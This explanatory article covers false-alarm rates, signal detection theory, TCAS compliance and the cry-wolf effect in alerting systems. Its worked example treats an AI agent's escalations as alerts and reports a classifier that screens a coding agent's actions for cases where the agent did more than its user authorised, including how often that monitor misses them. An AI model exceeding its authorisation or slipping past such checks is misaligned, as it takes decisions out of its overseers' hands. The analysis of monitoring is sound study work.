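# False alarm rates, the cry-wolf effect and human compliance with automated alerts

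## How alerts go wrong and how the errors are counted

An automated alert, or alarm, is a signal from a machine that it has detected an event needing a person's attention, such as smoke in a storeroom, ice on an aircraft or a threat in a suitcase. All such systems miss some dangers and sound some false alerts, because their sensors are noisy and dangerous events resemble harmless ones. Designers can usually reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other, and most prefer a false alert to a missed danger. But someone who has walked to the storeroom twenty times and found no smoke may be slower to go the next time, or not go at all. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have examined this problem since at least the 1980s, largely in aviation, driving and process control. It now also arises with AI agents, which are programs that carry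 out long tasks on a person's behalf and sometimes have to stop and ask that person for a decision.

A cockpit traffic alert illustrates the four possible outcomes. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave student pilots a joystick task that stood in for flying and a small display of nearby aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and an alert went off when the software predicted that one would come within three miles. Of the 80 aircraft, 46 were actually on course to do so. The alert went off for 36 of these (hits) and stayed silent for the other 10 (misses). Of the 34 harmless aircraft, 10 set it off (false alarms) and 24 did not (correct rejections).

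The software's hit rate, the share of real conflicts that set off an alert, was 36 out of 46, or 78%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that set off an alert, was 10 out of 34, or 29%.

### Threshold and discriminability

Signal detection theory is the standard mathematical account of hit rates and false-alarm rates. It assumes that a detector reduces each case to a single number, the strength of the evidence that an event is present. Real events usually give higher numbers than harmless cases, but noise spreads both groups out, so plotting how often each number occurs in each group gives two overlapping bell curves. The designer picks a threshold, and the system raises an alert whenever the evidence exceeds it. The hit rate is the share of the event curve's area that lies above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for the harmless curve.

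Lowering the threshold enlarges both areas, so the detector misses fewer events but raises more false alarms. Raising the threshold does the reverse. Moving the threshold therefore can't reduce both errors at once. Only a better detector, whose curves are farther apart, can do that.

The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is the detector's discriminability, d′ (read "d-prime"). If both curves are normal and equally wide, the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$ are enough to calculate it:

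$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. The same two rates locate the threshold:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

A value of zero puts the threshold midway between the curves, and a negative value means a low, or sensitive, threshold. (Many papers call d′ "sensitivity", which is unfortunate, because a detector with poor discriminability can have a very sensitive threshold.)

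Wickens and Colcombe ran their experiment again with a lower threshold. Missed conflicts fell from 10 to 4, and the pilots got 16 false alarms instead of 10. This raised the hit rate to 91% and the false-alarm rate to 47%. By the formula above, d′ was about 1.3 at the first setting and 1.4 at the second, so the detector was hardly any better.

Discriminability often depends on how early the warning must come. Wickens and Colcombe note that an alert for planning a route must predict aircraft paths further ahead than a last-moment collision alarm, and that predictions become less certain the further ahead they go. A later warning can use better evidence, but it leaves less time to act.

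### What an alert is worth when events are rare

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate describe the machine. The person who hears an alert needs to know something else, namely how likely it is that this alert is true. That is the positive predictive value (PPV). Its counterpart for silence is the negative predictive value (NPV), the probability that no event is present when the system is quiet:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}} \qquad \text{NPV} = \frac{\text{correct rejections}}{\text{correct rejections} + \text{misses}}$$

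Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, assume that people who work with an alarm learn its predictive values more or less accurately, but not its hit and false-alarm rates. This is plausible because an operator sees each alert and often finds out whether it was correct, whereas the false-alarm rate also depends on the harmless cases that triggered no alert, which nobody counts.

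Both predictive values depend on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event is really present. With $b$ for the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{H\,b}{H\,b + F\,(1-b)}$$

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give the example of an airport scanner that recognises 95% of threats and correctly passes 95% of harmless bags, when 1% of bags contain a threat. Out of 10,000 bags, 100 are dangerous and the scanner flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless bags. So 95 of 590 alerts are true, a PPV of 16%. An alert still carries a lot of information, because it raises the probability of a threat from 1% to 16%. But about five in six alerts are false, even though the scanner is 95% accurate.

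The same arithmetic applies to the cockpit experiment, in which more than half of the aircraft were on a conflicting course. In the laboratory, lowering the threshold as Wickens and Colcombe did caught six more conflicts and added six false alarms. If only one aircraft in a hundred were on a conflicting course, the same change would catch 13 more conflicts per 10,000 aircraft and add roughly 1,750 false alarms. The PPV would be under 3% at either setting. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) likewise pointed out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that car collisions are so rare that even a detector with a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate will give mostly false alarms.

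Although a low base rate makes alarms less trustworthy, it makes silence more trustworthy because there are few faults to miss. Manzey and colleagues varied the PPV of alarms from 0.1 to 0.9 by changing how often faults occurred. As the PPV rose, the NPV fell from 0.98 to 0.41.

People find it hard to derive a detector's predictive values from its hit and correct-rejection rates, although the base rate is the only other number they need. Du and colleagues had 60 participants steer simulated drones and look for threats in the drones' photographs with the help of an imperfect detector. Some participants were told its predictive values, some its overall success rate, and some its hit and correct-rejection rates. The last group relied on the detector less appropriately and scored lower.

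### Two quantities under one name

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alert. The false-alarm share is the share of alerts that are false, or one minus the PPV. For the airport scanner, the rate is 5% and the share is 84%. Researchers use "false alarm rate" for both, and a reader who confuses them can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Even within one experiment, different ways of counting errors can give very different figures. In Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, one group used an aid that produced 40 hits, 32 false alarms, 8 correct rejections and no misses. The aid gave an alert on 80% of the harmless trials, but only 44% of its alerts were false. It was right on 60% of all trials, which is apparently why the condition is labelled FA60.

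Weather forecasters have had the most trouble with these terms. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) reported a national "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for American tornado warnings in 2003. This figure is a false-alarm share, meaning that about three warnings in four were false. In a *CORRIGENDUM* (2009), they said they should have written "false alarm ratio" and reported that 10 of 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals had used the two terms inconsistently with the accepted definitions. The Japan Meteorological Agency (2019) also divides false alarms by all alerts to get its false alarm ratio, but notes that the denominator is sometimes the total number of cases, which gives a third quantity.

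Human-factors papers also use the term "false alarm rate" inconsistently. Wickens and Colcombe report false-alarm rates with harmless cases as the denominator, but in their introduction they write that a low base rate raises "the false alarm rate" when designers also want few misses. That claim makes most sense if it refers to the share of alerts that are false, because at a fixed threshold a change in the base rate does not change the false-alarm rate. The only safe way to tell which measure is meant is to check the denominator.

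People can also disagree about which alerts count as false. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee (2007) distinguish false alarms, which occur at random with no threat that a driver could connect them to, from unnecessary alarms, which occur in situations that the algorithm classes as hazardous but the driver does not. A tally of outcomes would normally count the two together, but drivers may well feel differently about them because an unnecessary alarm has a visible cause.

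### A worked example: an agent that can stop and ask

An AI agent in the current sense is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages or act in other ways. The agent escalates when it stops or flags its work so that a person can decide. Escalation is a kind of alert, and the event it should detect is an action that a person ought to decide on. A miss is such an action that the agent takes without asking, and a false alarm is a request that the person did not need to see.

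Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of which need a person's attention, and a detector scores the evidence for each action. Scores for the harmless actions follow a normal curve centred on 0, and scores for the other 10 follow one centred on about 2.93. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so the detector's d′ is about 2.93. Threshold A is 1.28 on this scale and threshold B is 2.33. The counts are averages over many such runs, so some are fractions.

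| | Threshold A (sensitive) | Threshold B (strict) |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 10 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| Misses, out of 10 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| False alarms, out of 990 | 99 | 9.9 |
| Correct rejections, out of 990 | 891 | 980.1 |
| Alerts in total | 108.5 | 17.2 |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 1% |
| False-alarm share | 91% | 58% |
| PPV | 9% | 42% |
| NPV | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Threshold A sends the person about 108 requests, of which one in eleven matters. Threshold B sends 17, of which about two in five matter, but it lets more than a quarter of the important actions go ahead unreviewed. A produces about 40 more false alerts for each additional important action it catches. The NPV is nearly the same for both, even though A misses only a fifth as many important actions as B, so a person who judged the agent by how often it was right not to ask would hardly notice which threshold it had.

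A better detector would help, up to a point. Combining A's 95% hit rate with B's 1% false-alarm rate would require raising d′ to about 4, and about half the alerts would still be false (9.9 of about 19).

A working system achieves similar values. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the actions of the company's coding agent before they run. Its fast first stage, instructed to err towards blocking, flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of a set of real cases in which the agent did more than its user had authorised. That gives a d′ of about 2.9, close to the example. A slower second stage then reasons about the flagged actions. With both stages, the false-alarm rate is 0.4% and the miss rate is 17%, which gives a d′ of about 3.6.

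Part of that improvement in false alarms comes from a stricter threshold. On the equal-width model, raising the first stage's threshold until it also missed 17% would have cut its false-alarm rate to about 2.7%, and better discrimination accounts for the rest of the fall to 0.4%. The miss rates come from only 52 cases, so the true value for the full pipeline could easily be 10% or 30%. A flag from this classifier goes first to the agent, which looks for a safer route. A person gets involved only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. The figures are good evidence of how well a detector can sort an agent's actions, but they don't measure how a person would respond to its alerts.

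The base rate of 1% is an assumption, and the right value surely differs between kinds of work. For a sense of scale, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated from nearly a million tool calls that 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model classified the actions. Not every irreversible action needs a person, since an email to a customer cannot be unsent but many such emails are routine.

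### Compliance, reliance and the cry-wolf effect

These calculations leave out how people respond to alerts. Joachim Meyer suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, compliance and reliance, and developed the idea in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance means doing what the alert asks when it sounds. Reliance means continuing with other work, without checking for the hazard, while the alert is silent. For example, a pilot complies with a traffic alert when she turns as soon as it sounds, and relies on it when she keeps her eyes on the flight instruments because it hasn't sounded.

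Many experimenters measure compliance by how quickly people respond to alerts, or how many they answer, and reliance by performance on a second task, since someone who distrusts the system's silence keeps looking away from that task to check. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, instead used signal detection theory to work out each participant's threshold for declaring a threat, with and without the machine's help. They defined compliance as how far an alert lowers that threshold, and reliance as how far an all-clear raises it. A compliance score of zero means that the participant was no readier to declare a threat after an alert than without the machine's help.

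According to Wiczorek and colleagues' summary of Meyer's analysis, compliance ought to depend only on the PPV and reliance only on the NPV. When an alert sounds, how often alerts are true should matter, but how trustworthy silence is should not. Whether people keep the two separate is disputed. If they do, lowering the threshold should increase reliance and reduce compliance. Fewer misses make silence more trustworthy, so people can give more attention to their other work, while the additional false alarms make each alert less believable and interrupt that work more often.

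The cry-wolf effect is a loss of compliance after people experience false alarms. They respond more slowly to later alerts, or not at all, even when the alerts are true. Ignoring a false alarm does no harm and saves time, but a person who can't tell which alerts are false risks ignoring true ones too. A detector that catches 95% of events may therefore protect against far fewer. A slow response is not always a bad one, however. Wickens and Colcombe expected that pilots who hesitated might judge conflicts more accurately, because the aircraft would be closer by then.

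There are three main views on what designers should do about false alarms. One is that they should keep the alert sensitive, because a missed danger usually does far more harm than an unnecessary check. Another is that they should reduce false alarms with a higher threshold or a better detector, because an alert can't protect people who have stopped responding to it, however rarely it misses a danger. The third is that they should show how probable the event is or make it easy to check other data before acting, so that people can pick out the true alerts even when most are false.

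## The case for a sensitive threshold

The first argument for a sensitive threshold is that a miss can do much more harm than a false alarm. Checking a storeroom and finding no smoke takes a few minutes, but an undetected fire there could destroy the building. People also discover a false alarm as soon as they check, whereas they often discover a miss only through the damage. An alert leaves the decision with a person, who can look and conclude that nothing is wrong, but without an alert nobody looks. Engineers call a design fail-safe if its failures leave people safe, and a detector with a low threshold fails mostly in that way.

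Raising the threshold may also help less than hoped. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that when dangers are rare, a higher threshold loses some true alerts, and most of the remaining alerts are often still false.

An experiment by Wickens and Colcombe also gives some support for a low threshold. Pilots whose cockpit alert had the lower threshold were much better at telling conflicts from harmless aircraft (their own d′ was 3.4, against 1.9 at the higher threshold), and their error on the joystick task was about 11% smaller. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that their data favoured a low threshold, but they could not fully explain the gain in accuracy, which is surprisingly large for a detector that had hardly changed. They also tested each threshold on a different group of only 12 student pilots. About 70% of alerts were true even at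 the lower threshold, and the researchers advised caution about systems in which most alerts are false.

### How designers set thresholds

Designers seem to act on the fail-safe argument without often examining it closely. Wickens and Colcombe, citing Getty and colleagues, write that designers typically choose a low threshold because they assume misses are worse than false alarms. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, report that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly demand a high hit rate without mentioning the false-alarm rate, and that manufacturers accept this. Such a specification is easy to meet, since a detector that sounds constantly has a hit rate of 100%.

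Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, had already complained that people in many practical fields did not appreciate even the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation. These are the judgements of researchers who wanted designers to calculate their thresholds, not surveys of designers. But Swets and colleagues describe an example from the inspection of aircraft parts, a 1970s US Air Force study in which 121 technicians at 17 bases used ultrasound to look for cracks in a set of 149 metal specimens. Their false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%, so nobody was controlling how much evidence a technician needed before reporting a crack.

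### The threshold that costs least

Suppose that a false alarm costs $C_{FA}$, a miss costs $C_M$, and correct outcomes cost nothing. For a case with evidence $x$, an alert risks a false alarm and silence risks a miss. The alert therefore has the lower expected cost when

$$P(\text{event} \mid x)\; C_M > P(\text{no event} \mid x)\; C_{FA}$$

By Bayes' theorem, the odds of an event given the evidence are the odds beforehand, $b/(1-b)$, multiplied by the likelihood ratio $L(x)$. Here $b$ is again the base rate, and $L(x)$ is the height of the event curve at $x$ divided by the height of the harmless curve. It measures how many times more common that evidence is among real events than among harmless cases. Substituting and rearranging gives the rule for when to alert:

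$$L(x) > \frac{1-b}{b} \times \frac{C_{FA}}{C_M}$$

Swets and colleagues credit Peterson, Birdsall and Fox with deriving the general version in 1954. That version adds the benefit of a correct rejection to $C_{FA}$ and the benefit of a hit to $C_M$.

The first factor on the right is the odds against an event. If one case in a hundred is a real event, this factor equals 99, so with equal costs an alert would need evidence 99 times as common among events as among harmless cases. The second factor is the cost of a false alarm as a fraction of the cost of a miss, and the fail-safe argument concerns only this factor. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the two factors cancel and the best threshold is where the curves cross. A lower threshold would be justified only if a miss cost more than 99 times as much as a false alarm.

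So showing that misses are much worse than false alarms isn't enough to justify a sensitive threshold. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) likewise argue that how much evidence scientists should require before accepting a claim depends on the base rate as well as the consequences of error. Swets and colleagues describe HIV tests whose manufacturers kept the same thresholds for groups in which between 30 and 45,000 people per 100,000 carried the virus. If the consequences of each error were the same in every group, the best likelihood-ratio threshold would have ranged from about 3,000 in the group with the fewest carriers to nearly 1 in the group with the most. The same researchers grant that "lives versus dollars" favours a low threshold for detecting cracks in aircraft wings, but add that cracks are so rare that even a moderate or strict threshold tends to produce an unworkable number of false alarms.

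A false alarm can also do more harm than the person who answers it realizes. A pilot who circles the field after a false wind-shear alarm loses some time and fuel, but Swets and colleagues note that one such aircraft can put extra strain on controllers at a busy airport for several hours. Treating the harm of a miss as infinite doesn't help either, because the rule would then require an alert in every case, and the recipient would learn nothing from it.

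Even so, the rule can justify an alert that is almost always false. It is equivalent to alerting whenever the probability of an event exceeds $C_{FA}/(C_{FA}+C_M)$, which is 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Swets and colleagues cite a much more extreme case, a proposed detector of plastic explosives in luggage that would have raised an estimated five million false alarms for every bomb it found. If searching a bag cost one dollar, the detector would be worth running as long as finding a bomb prevented more than five million dollars of harm, and a bomb that brought down an airliner would do far more. However, the calculation assumes that inspectors would search bags as carefully after millions of false alarms as they did at the start.

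### Applying the rule to an agent

For the AI agent in the worked example, if the person always responds correctly, the misses and false alarms per 1,000 actions cost

$$\text{A: } 0.5\,C_M + 99\,C_{FA} \qquad \text{B: } 2.7\,C_M + 9.9\,C_{FA}$$

A is cheaper when $2.2\,C_M > 89.1\,C_{FA}$, which means when a miss costs more than about 40 false alarms. If each false alarm takes a minute of the person's time, the totals in minutes are:

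| Cost of one miss | Threshold A (sensitive) | Threshold B (strict) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 109 | 64 |
| 1 hour | 129 | 172 |
| 8 hours | 339 | 1,306 |

Answering a true alert takes time too. If that is also a minute, the break-even ratio rises by exactly one.

The break-even only determines which of these two thresholds is better. The likelihood ratio is about 0.59 at A and 12.5 at B, so by the rule A is the best possible threshold if a miss is as bad as about 170 false alarms, and B is the best if a miss is as bad as about 8. If a miss is as bad as 40 false alarms, a threshold of roughly 1.8 on the evidence scale would lead to about a quarter less harm than either. For an agent that might delete a customer's only copy of a database, a miss could easily be as bad as thousands of false alarms, and even A would be too strict.

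### Rules that require a response

These totals assume that the person answers every alert. Manzey and colleagues observe that someone who weighed the expected harms would answer either all alerts or none, depending on the PPV. At threshold A each true alert comes with about ten false ones, so answering them all is worthwhile if a miss is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. If a designer chose A over B because a miss is more than 40 times as bad, a recipient who weighs the two errors the same way should be willing to answer every alert.

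The person who receives the alerts, however, may weigh false alarms and misses differently. Each false alarm interrupts her own work, while the harm from a miss may fall on someone else or seem too unlikely to worry about. One way to keep her from ignoring a sensitive alert is to remove her discretion, with a procedure that requires a response to every alert however many are false.

The Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners works under such a procedure. It first warns the crew of nearby traffic. If it then calculates a risk of collision, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend, level off or otherwise control vertical speed. International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standards require crews to comply unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, according to NBAA (2012), an American business-aviation association. ICAO expects crews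 to begin responding within five seconds. The advisory takes precedence over instructions from air traffic control, according to the flight-operations group OPSGROUP.

One reason the rule is so strict is that TCAS coordinates the advisories of the two aircraft, so each crew's safety depends partly on what the other does. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), from the European air-navigation organisation EUROCONTROL, describes a controller who, busy with another conflict, was late in telling a Boeing 737 to descend. The 737 was by then less than five nautical miles from an ATR 72 flying towards it at the same height. A few seconds later the ATR 72's pilot received a TCAS advisory to descend as well, and followed it. The 737's own advisory was to climb, the opposite of the controller's instruction.

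Crews are also in a poor position to tell which advisories are false. Pilots and controllers sometimes judge an advisory's usefulness from what they could see, but according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Bulletin*, only an investigation with all the recordings can assess it fully.

The rule also places little burden on crews. Most advisories change an aircraft's height by less than 500 feet, according to OPSGROUP, and under guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, crews return to their assigned level once the system announces that the conflict is over. Advisories are also rare. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, found one for every 6,567 flight hours in a year of European radar data. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years.

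Many of these advisories are probably unnecessary. Two-thirds were instructions to level off, which TCAS often issues when two aircraft are climbing or descending quickly towards assigned levels 1,000 feet apart. TCAS predicts a collision from their speeds, although both crews intend to level off in time and the controller has separated them correctly.

### How far pilots comply

Pilots follow these advisories much less reliably than the rule requires. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* summarises the revised results of the European study, which cover 1,176 advisories that lasted more than eight seconds. Eight seconds after the advisory, crews were flying the required vertical speed in 38% of cases by one method of assessment and 55% by another. After twelve seconds, they were doing so in 55% of cases by the first method and 54% by the second.

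The two methods differ far more on the most dangerous error, flying in the opposite direction. The rate after eight seconds is 34% by the first method and 1% by the second. The second method is more lenient when a crew has to make a large change, such as from a climb to a descent. An aircraft making such a change may still be climbing a few seconds after its pilot has reacted, so the 34% probably includes many crews who were complying slowly. Radar data can also lag by up to three seconds. For the United States, NBAA quotes an estimate that crews comply with 65 to 70% of advisories that require a manoeuvre. American rules let pilots disregard an advisory when they have definitely seen the other aircraft, so some of the crews who did not comply may have been within the rules.

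None of this shows that false alarms cause the non-compliance. The European study did not look into reasons, and there are several other possible causes. OPSGROUP mentions crews who doubt that a heavy aircraft near its maximum altitude can climb as instructed. Training is another possible cause, since pilots practise some of the more demanding advisories only about 30% of the time, according to the *TCAS RA Survey*.

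If needless advisories had taught crews to ignore the system, crews would presumably follow the instruction to level off least often. In the first edition of the European study, they followed it 40% of the time, compared with 20 to 25% for instructions to climb or descend. This is only weak evidence against a cry-wolf effect, because levelling off usually takes a smaller change, which is easier to complete in eight seconds. Also, with one advisory every several years, few pilots get enough false ones to learn much from them.

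TCAS remains useful despite imperfect compliance. Schäfer, Olive and colleagues state in *OpenSky Report 2019* that mandatory collision-avoidance systems have significantly reduced the likelihood of mid-air collisions even though traffic has grown. In IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the international federations of pilots and controllers responded to the European figures by calling for prompt, correct responses and better training. Airbus made its A380 and A350 fly the manoeuvre automatically, partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or wrongly, according to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*. But Olszta and Olson, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, report that some aviation organisations want fewer advisories, especially where crews see them as unnecessary.

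### What the calculation assumes about the recipient

Partial compliance does not by itself undermine the case for a sensitive threshold. Suppose the person answers a fixed share $r$ of alerts, whether true or false, and an ignored false alarm does no harm. Threshold A then catches $2.2r$ more of the important actions than B and wastes the person's time on $89.1r$ more false alarms. The $r$ cancels, so A is still better once a miss does more harm than about 40 answered false alarms.

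The response rate cancels only if it is the same at both thresholds, so the break-even of 40 depends on people answering the same share of alerts when 91% are false as when 58% are. The TCAS figures cannot show whether that is realistic, because they don't compare the same crews' responses under different thresholds.

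## The case for fewer false alarms

An alert prevents harm only if someone acts on it. If people respond to only one in five alerts from a detector that catches 95% of events, it prevents no more harm than a detector that catches 19% and always gets a response. People who want fewer false alarms argue that recipients respond less often as false alarms accumulate, so a designer who lowers the threshold to catch a few more events may prevent fewer accidents overall. If they are right, the response rate depends on the threshold, and the break-even of 40 false alarms per miss no longer holds.

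Breznitz (1984), in *Cry Wolf*, attributed the fall in responses to a loss of credibility. After a false alarm, people believe the next warning less, fear it less and do less to protect themselves. Breznitz's experiments began with a simple threat and later added a means of protection, time pressure and a task. One line of work examined attempts to restore credibility by explaining what had caused the false alarms. The cry-wolf effect has since become a concern in disaster planning. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) lists a high share of false alarms among the factors that make people less likely to act before a hazard.

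People may also ignore alerts without having lost faith in them. A person who knows that nine alerts in ten are false may decide that answering them isn't worth her time. An apology or a good explanation might repair lost credibility, but it would do little to persuade someone who has correctly judged that the alerts aren't worth answering.

### The alarm and the person as a pair

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated the alarm and the person who hears it as two detectors, each with its own noisy data about the state of a process. When the alarm sounds, the person checks her data and decides whether the alarm is right. If she does nothing while the alarm is silent, the two work in series. She deals with an event only if the alarm detects it and she then confirms it, so their hit rates multiply. An alarm that catches 95% of events, paired with a person who acts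 on 80% of true alerts, gives a combined hit rate of 76%.

Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm the best hit and false-alarm rates of its own, according to Sorkin and Woods, whose analysis showed that this threshold is not the best one for the pair. A small change to the earlier rule for the best threshold shows why. Let $r_T$ be the share of true alerts that the person acts on and $r_F$ the share of false ones. An alert in a real event now prevents the miss only with probability $r_T$, and an alert in a harmless case does its harm only with probability $r_F$. The rule for when to alert becomes

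$$L(x) > \frac{1-b}{b} \times \frac{r_F\,C_{FA}}{r_T\,C_M}$$

If the person is good at recognising false alerts, $r_F$ is much smaller than $r_T$, and the best threshold is lower than it would be for the alarm alone, because she can filter out false alarms but can't catch events that never triggered an alert. Checking alerts also takes her time, which pushes the threshold back up somewhat. If she can't tell true alerts from false ones, $r_T$ and $r_F$ are equal and cancel, which is why a fixed response rate made no difference to the earlier break-even.

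Treating the alarm and the person as a pair supports fewer false alarms only if $r_T$ changes with the threshold. Otherwise, with a careful, unhurried person, it supports more. If people answer a smaller share of alerts when more of them are false, each additional false alarm also lowers the chance of a response to every true alert. The rule above leaves out that effect, so in that case the best threshold is higher than the rule gives. Sorkin and Woods found that the pair's performance was highly sensitive to how the alarm's threshold interacted with the person's way of monitoring, and that designers could gain a lot by choosing the threshold with the person's workload in mind.

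The second detector may also add less than it seems to if the person looks at the same data that set off the alarm, because she will tend to make the same mistakes. In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) had people watch a system for abnormal states with the help of an automatic alarm while also doing an easy or difficult tracking task. The person and the alarm used the same, partly shared or separate information. The more information they shared, the worse the pair was at telling abnormal states from normal ones. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, particularly where the information overlapped most, which the researchers thought was the more realistic case.

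People also tend to adjust too little to alerts and all-clears. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier evidence for what it calls a "sluggish" strategy, in which people become more willing to report an event after an alert and less willing after an all-clear, but by less than they should. This differs from ignoring alarms and would occur even with an alarm that was usually right.

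### Response times and response rates

Getty and colleagues measured how quickly people responded to warnings of different PPVs while doing a tracking task. Bonuses and penalties rewarded both accurate tracking and fast responses to warnings, so participants lost out if they left the tracking task for a false warning. At high PPVs, responses were quick. At middle to low PPVs, response times fell into two clusters, one quick and one slow, with few in between. At low PPVs, most responses were slow. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary of the figures, quick responses predominated at PPVs of 0.39 and above, and slow ones at 0.25, the lowest PPV tested.

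Getty and colleagues considered these strategies "essentially optimal" for the rewards on offer. If so, the change between 0.25 and 0.39 reflects the rewards more than human patience. A quick response is worthwhile when the PPV exceeds the loss from a needless interruption divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from a late response to a true warning. People should therefore switch at a PPV between 0.25 and 0.39 if a late response loses them about 1.6 to 3 times as much as a needless interruption, and at a different PPV if the rewards are different.

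Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how often people responded to alarms as well as how quickly. Their 138 undergraduates did a demanding hand-eye coordination task while alarms went off. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. The alarms had three levels of urgency, shown by green, yellow and red lights with matching cockpit sounds. About 90% of participants showed probability matching, meaning that they answered roughly the share of alarms they could expect to be true. The other 10% or so were extreme responders, who answered all the alarms or none.

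This result is worse for alarm designers than that of Getty and colleagues, because a person who matches probabilities leaves a quarter of alarms unanswered even when three in four are true. If she can't tell true alarms from false ones, she ignores a quarter of the true ones. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the doctoral thesis behind the paper, Bliss (1993) also reported that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly. But a colour and a sound are weak substitutes for real danger, so the thesis doesn't show that a large difference in actual stakes would have as little effect.

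### A simulated chemical plant

The most detailed evidence on how response rates depend on the PPV comes from the first of four experiments by Manzey and colleagues. They paid 56 students to do two tasks in a simulated chemical plant. In one, the student subtracted the amount of a chemical in stock from the amount required and ordered the difference. In the other, containers of finished product passed a control station, where an automatic system showed a green light if it rated the quality acceptable and a red light if it did not. The student had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass, and could not check whether the light was right.

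Every student used the same system, which had a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4. Its d′ was about 1.1, much lower than that of the detectors discussed so far. The researchers set a different PPV for each of five groups by changing the share of containers that were faulty, from 5% to 81%. The PPVs were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A correct decision about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two, whether the mistake was a needless rework or a missed fault. Each correct order earned 1.5 points, and the points were converted into a bonus that could more than double a student's pay.

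All the students first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision. They then estimated how many hits, misses and false alarms there had been, mostly quite accurately. The researchers showed them the true numbers, so they knew how unreliable the alarms were before the test began. The test consisted of two blocks of 100 containers, without the buzzer.

In the second block, students answered about 16% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and nearly all of them at 0.7 and 0.9, with a sharp rise between 0.5 and 0.7. Individuals differed widely at the lower PPVs, although the averages there looked like almost perfect probability matching. The group counts below follow from the totals and test statistics the researchers report.

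| PPV | Students | Ignored 90% or more | Answered some | Answered 90% or more | Average share answered by those who answered some |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 66% |
| 0.7 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | – |

Of the 35 students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored almost every alarm, 16 answered some and 3 answered almost all. Those who answered some mostly responded to a larger share of alarms than were true, so they were not matching probabilities. The difference was statistically reliable in every group except the 0.3 group, where the comparison included only five people.

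Extreme responding was much more common here than in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues, partly because the range included PPVs of 0.1 and 0.9, where probability matching looks almost the same as extreme responding. But even in the three middle groups, 17 of 34 students were extreme responders. Whether people can check the alarm may also matter. Manzey and colleagues cite Bliss's later review of his own experiments, in which extreme responding never exceeded 12% when participants could check whether an alarm was true and reached 52% when they could not.

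Ignoring alarms left more time for other work. Students in the three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less completed more orders than those in the other two. Some of that difference may be due to fewer alarms. Because so few containers were faulty, the group with a PPV of 0.1 heard about 42 alarms per block, while the group with a PPV of 0.9 heard about 72. The number of alarms alone did not discourage students from responding, since those who heard the most also answered the largest share.

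At the lowest PPV, the alarm detected 80% of faulty containers, but students responded to only about one alarm in six. They had no information to tell true alarms from false ones. If they responded to both at the same rate, the students and the alarm together caught only around 13% of the faults.

### Whether ignoring alarms is reasonable

It is tempting to call this a failure of discipline, but under the rules of the experiment the students who ignored alarms at low PPVs were playing well. Suppose that a person answers a share $r$ of alarms and can't tell the true ones from the false. Her expected cost per alarm is

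$$r\,(1-\text{PPV})\,C_{FA} + (1-r)\,\text{PPV}\,C_M$$

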